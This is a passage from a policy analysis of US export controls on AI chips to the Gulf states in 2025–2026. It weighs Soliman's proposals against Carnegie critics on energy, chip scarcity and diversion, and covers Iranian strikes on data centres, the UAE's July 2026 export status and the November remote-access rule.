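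The first approvals for G42 and Humain after the rescission covered 35,000 GB300s each. If each GB300 scores at least 40,000 TPP, the approximate figure for the slightly older GB200, each approval came to at least 1,400 million TPP. That is almost twice the rescinded rule's default cap for an entire country over three years. But under the rule, a company with national validated end-user status could have reached up to about three and a half times as much as either approval in 2027.

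It was also much less than the companies had hoped for. Just Security reports that G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year in earlier discussions, while Humain had announced plans for 600,000 over three years. Delivery was slow too. Humain received at least some chips in December 2025, but by July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size.

Soliman had anticipated this problem in his memo. He wanted the government to define the time between approval and delivery, so that chips would arrive when a data centre was ready for them. He warned that delays would reduce the return on the investment because the chips become outdated quickly.

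He also wanted the Commerce Department to publish the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" it had attached to the sales. He argued that clear standards for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries would give chipmakers and data centre operators the confidence to invest. He hoped to extend the same "plug-and-play" arrangement to the other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia, but other governments could hardly copy it while its main conditions remained unpublished.

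The Diffusion Rule had already met part of this demand. BIS had published a security baseline, reporting duties and chip allowances. Winter-Levy told Pasquali that the rule at least tried to clarify a complex and cumbersome process for foreign buyers. The rescission removed limits that Soliman disliked, but it also removed much of the predictability he requested eight months later.

### How far Washington followed his plan

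The agreement Trump signed in Abu Dhabi in May 2025 included some of what Soliman wanted. The UAE promised to align its national security regulations with those of the United States and to protect American technology from diversion, according to the White House statement quoted by KSL. It also promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. Sources told Reuters that the United States might let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, but the White House and Commerce Department statements did not mention wider access to chips.

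Investment became a condition for getting the chips. Soliman noted that BIS approved a first wave of exports to the UAE in October 2025, as the Emirati commitment to invest in the United States was confirmed. His proposal for Saudi Arabia had tied access to security and shared governance and set no investment quota. AGSI described the Emirati agreement as preliminary and wrote that the Gulf deals had moved more slowly than expected.

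In March 2026, the Commerce Department came closer to a worldwide system by drafting regulations that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). An industry source called the draft "diffusion 2.0" in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026). The department said officials were discussing "formalizing" the approach it had used in its Middle East agreements. It withdrew the draft within about a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

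Axios wrote that Trump sees chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries and would probably want some control over how much access each gets. That is an obstacle to Soliman's request for fixed timelines and public standards, because committing to them would leave Trump with less to bargain with.

In July 2026, the US government exempted the UAE government and approved companies from the licence requirement, which in one respect went further than Soliman had asked. He had wanted wider access to come with binding duties, but Just Security found no sign that the UAE had made new security commitments in return.

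In November 2026, the UAE and Qatar joined Israel, the United States and other partners in signing the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes it as a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and need protection, with five proposed working groups. Al-Monitor did not name Saudi Arabia, for which Soliman had designed his exchange, among the Middle Eastern signatories.

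## Does sending AI chips to the Gulf serve US interests?

Soliman argues that it does, because the Gulf has the electricity and money to build data centres quickly, and they would run on American technology. The most direct case against large sales appeared in Foreign Policy on 8 May 2025, three days after his essay on Saudi Arabia. In *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, warned the Trump administration against approving the hundreds of thousands, or even millions, of chips it was then considering.

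They would have let American companies build some data centres with local partners such as G42, while keeping the largest and most advanced sites out of the region. Emirati companies would have received only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, Gulf states would have had to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries, pass their own export control laws, keep American equipment apart from Chinese equipment, and let US companies and officials check how the American equipment was being used.

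Much of this resembles the exchange Soliman had proposed for Saudi Arabia. The clearest difference is scale. In his December 2025 report, Soliman wanted a Gulf network that could train frontier models, the most advanced of their time, which the two Carnegie fellows wanted to prevent.

### Energy

Soliman expects electricity to limit the growth of AI more than chips will. In his 2026 primer, he cited an estimate that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity and projections that they would use 12% by 2028. He wrote that the world was racing to add 200 to 300 gigawatts of AI computing capacity within five years. The Gulf could help because it has oil, gas, growing solar capacity and nuclear power, while Europe's grids are already stretched. He also wanted the United States to expand its own power supply, but thought it could not keep up with demand alone.

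Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered these worries overblown. They blamed much of the American shortage on slow permitting, which federal and state regulators could speed up. They argued that if domestic projects still stalled, companies could build in Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway, which were far more reliable partners.

Soliman cited their article in his December report and replied that a network limited to traditional allies would be too small to meet demand, though he gave no estimate of how much the United States and its closest allies could build. He thought those alliances were strong enough to survive some data centres going elsewhere, but that American influence in the Gulf would suffer if Washington stayed away. His reply overstates their position, since they would have allowed some building in the Gulf.

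His own figures suggest that the Gulf would contribute fairly little to the worldwide expansion he describes. The primer projects that the region's data centre capacity will triple to 3.3 gigawatts by 2030. That increase of about 2.2 gigawatts is roughly 1% of the worldwide expansion. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar have larger plans for 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity, which would be about 3% to 5%.

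Much of the power supply would also have to be built. At full load, the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would need nearly the entire output of the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant, which already supplies a significant share of the country's electricity. The link between the six Gulf states' grids can carry only 1.2 gigawatts, and Soliman wants to expand it. Cooling is another constraint because the region is dry. Soliman reports that Saudi data centres consumed 15 billion litres of water in a year.

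Even before the war with Iran, the Gulf could connect data centres only slightly faster than the US. A Just Security article cites a model, published by two of its writers, in which the UAE took an average of about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, compared with about two years in the US.

Still, American companies have not solved the problem at home. According to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), Silicon Valley is exploring ways to move some of its computing abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE hope to attract it. This supports Soliman's claim that foreign sites are in demand. It also fits the Carnegie fellows' warning that cheap Gulf energy and capital would draw the industry out of the United States.

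### Scarcity

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued that every major AI company was trying to buy all the chips it could find, so more sales to Gulf companies would leave fewer for American ones. Selling only to US companies operating in the Gulf would not remove the problem, because once one developer used the region's cheap energy and capital, its rivals would feel pressure to follow.

Soliman partly conceded the point. Without more chip factories, he wrote in December, "every chip deployed in the Gulf could mean one less" for Europe or other allied markets. He did not mention American buyers, who were the Carnegie fellows' main concern. He argued that the Gulf was taking a role Europe should have filled, because the Gulf could supply the energy, capital and industrial scale. He proposed that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and others, build more factories, possibly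 including one in the Gulf.

New factories could ease a long shortage, but they take years to build, so they would do little for companies competing for chips now. Soliman's critics already worry about chips going to the Gulf, and a factory there would also bring chipmaking technology to the region.

Soliman estimates that each gigawatt requires 500,000 chips, so the planned 8 to 10 gigawatts would need 4 to 5 million. He expects the Gulf to take between 5% and 10% of new AI chips worldwide over the next decade. American companies could still use some of them, because they would own or rent part of the capacity.

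Whether those chips are a loss to the United States depends on the dispute about energy. An American company with a site and electricity ready could use them at home, but if it has no power for them, sending them to Abu Dhabi puts them to work sooner. Soliman's case is therefore stronger when American data centres are waiting for electricity than when they are waiting for chips. Neither he nor the Carnegie fellows measured which shortage was delaying more projects.

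### Diversion and dependence

A buyer can divert chips by reselling them and shipping them to China, or by keeping them in the Gulf and renting their computing power to a Chinese customer over the internet. Remote access is harder to detect by counting chips, because the chips don't move.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy feared that American technology would be used remotely or stolen. They acknowledged G42's steps away from China, but China was still the UAE's largest non-oil trading partner, and the two countries' air forces had held joint exercises in Xinjiang. They found it suspicious that Beijing, which usually objects when other countries reject Chinese technology, had not protested when G42 broke with Huawei. Saudi Arabia sold more oil to China than to any other country and had close ties to Russia. They added that both Gulf governments had spied on US citizens.

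They also worried about dependence. The United States had spent half a century trying to escape its reliance on Middle Eastern oil, which they thought had forced successive presidents to accommodate dictators. If the data centres behind the most advanced AI were in the same region, its rulers could gain a similar hold over Washington.

In *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, published in Foreign Policy that July, Soliman (2025) answered the political objection by rejecting "the narrow lens of the democracy-versus-autocracy framework". He argued that the UAE and Saudi Arabia had shown that they preferred American technology by working with US companies and investing in US infrastructure, and that China would quickly fill the gap if Washington turned them away.

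This is a reasonable answer to anyone who would exclude the Gulf monarchies simply because they are not democracies. But it does not address the evidence of how their governments behave with regard to China, Russia and surveillance. Soliman relied on safeguards to deal with that behavior, but left them largely undefined for chip exports.

He has a better answer on dependence. In the primer, he argued that losing a few data centres would not cause anything like an oil shock, because operators can copy data, move work between sites and build replacement capacity elsewhere. But he also called computing power "both hierarchical and scarce", because few companies and countries can produce it. The two claims are compatible if the chips in a data centre are harder to replace than the building. Replacing a large site would then require more of the chips that companies are already struggling to buy.

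### The 2026 attacks on data centres

In the February 2026 primer, Soliman acknowledged that an enemy could hit Gulf data centres, but predicted that strikes would not remove the Gulf states from the AI business "in any lasting way". One reason he gave was the number of planned sites, grids and operators.

Iran attacked within weeks, in retaliation for US and Israeli strikes. According to Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* (2026), drones and missiles damaged several Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Just Security reported in July that AWS servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Iranian missiles had hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again after a ceasefire collapsed, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards had released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus.

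Just Security also estimated what the war could do to the economics of a new data centre in the UAE. It assumed:

- a six-month delay in construction;
- a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment;
- war insurance costing 0.5% of the capital investment each year, or $5 million for every $1 billion spent.

Under these assumptions, which it called relatively conservative, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States. The delay alone would turn the UAE's two-month lead into a lag of about four months.

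The war may also make it harder to recruit staff. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia, so the UAE depends heavily on people who might work elsewhere.

Soliman's prediction has still held so far. Satellite images showed construction continuing at Stargate UAE. In June, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reported that speakers at a forum expected major companies to keep investing. Stronger evidence came in October, when Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE and Saudi* (Hancock, 2026). Deployment was to start by the end of the year, with larger phases from mid-2027.

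The evidence gives less support to his description of data centres as easy to recover. An outage of more than four months is a long time for a cloud provider's customers. They can move their work to another country, as he said, but this protects them more than the Gulf state, which loses the business. The planned sites are also less spread out than he suggested. The Abu Dhabi campus would put 5 gigawatts, at least half of the 8 to 10 gigawatts planned by the three countries, on a site of about 10 square miles.

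There are reasons besides the war to be cautious about Gulf plans. Just Security found signs of weaker demand for the most advanced chips, and before the fighting started, Saudi officials had begun to emphasise using AI over training new models.

Soliman had also argued that the United States could benefit from Gulf computing without defending it as it had defended oil. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), published in the Quincy Institute's magazine Responsible Statecraft, disputes that technology and military affairs can be separated this way. The institute favours a more restrained US foreign policy. The article argues that Washington made hosting data centres a test of loyalty and then used the centres for its own military, which helped make them targets. If so, choosing American technology carries a military risk for the Gulf even without a new defence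 commitment.

### The UAE's new status in July 2026

The US government responded to the UAE's wartime support by making it easier to send technology there. On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE out of the export control groups for missile technology and for chemical and biological weapons, and into Country Group A:5, which includes many of America's closest allies. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, and its commitment to prevent diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI projects with investment in American data centres.

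Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the rule placing the UAE in a new group "does not generally ease exports" of advanced computing equipment, including AI chips, to the country. BIS kept the licence requirement but exempted a list of buyers. The Federal Register text names G42, its cloud computing company Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. UAE government agencies are also exempt, but state-owned companies and government contractors are exempt only if BIS lists them separately.

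G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies" or apply to keep their approval. BIS did not define the phrase. Just Security reports an Emirati promise that American investors would own most of G42, which could give Washington more oversight of the company.

New shipments to the exempt buyers were no longer subject to the conditions in individual licences. BIS had used those licences to impose security and reporting duties and to limit Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centres. Just Security warned that the US government would now have less information about how the chips were used and less authority to intervene. General prohibitions on dangerous uses and barred users still applied, and BIS still had an export control officer in the UAE.

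The rule gave G42 the quick access that Soliman had wanted for trusted allies, and it requires the commerce secretary to decide within 30 days whether to approve new applicants. But it did not include the binding duties and shared oversight that he had wanted in return. It relied on existing Emirati commitments, and Washington removed the licence conditions before settling what G42's conversion into an American company would involve.

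It is also uncertain how long the arrangement will last. Just Security suggests that the Trump family's financial ties to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, may have helped the UAE's case, and that a change of leadership in Washington could put the decision at risk. Soliman wanted predictable access, which a rule open to suspicions of favouritism is unlikely to provide.

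### Gulf access in late 2026

In November, the US government restored some control over remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule. It took effect on 19 November and applies worldwide, including to Gulf data centres, though it was not written specifically for them.

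As Morrison Foerster explains, suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 300 GB200-generation chips. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between them. Data centres already providing that much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk restrictions on future exports.

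The new control should also cover G42. BIS put the control in Part 744 of the export regulations, and the July rule stated that approved status in the UAE does not override that part's licence requirements. This closes much of the remote access gap that Just Security identified, but it does not restore all the security and reporting duties in the old licences.

Under the July and November rules, the position for advanced AI chips is as follows:

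| Buyer | Licence needed? | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and Core42 in the UAE | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS renews it |
| Eight named US companies in the UAE | No | Includes their subsidiaries |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
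| Other companies in the UAE | Yes | They can apply for exemption |
| Buyers in the other five Gulf states | Yes | BIS decides on licences |

The exemptions in the table do not override the new control on serving Chinese customers.

Access also depends on suppliers and on politics in Washington. *What does Nvidia CEO's resignation mean for the Middle East's AI buildout?* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November. Soliman told Hancock that Nvidia's relationship with the Gulf was "pretty solid and institutional" because the deals with G42 and Humain rested on agreements between governments. He thought Huang's departure would slow the relationship somewhat without changing its direction.

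Winter-Levy also expected Nvidia to honour its existing contracts, but to watch more closely how customers used the chips and announce fewer new deals. In Congress, the scandal strengthened calls to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, pressed for tighter rules.

Gulf states have no general formula for access to US chips that they can plan around. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's arrangement to serve as the template if Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf states. For now, Humain needs licences for chips that G42 can import without them.
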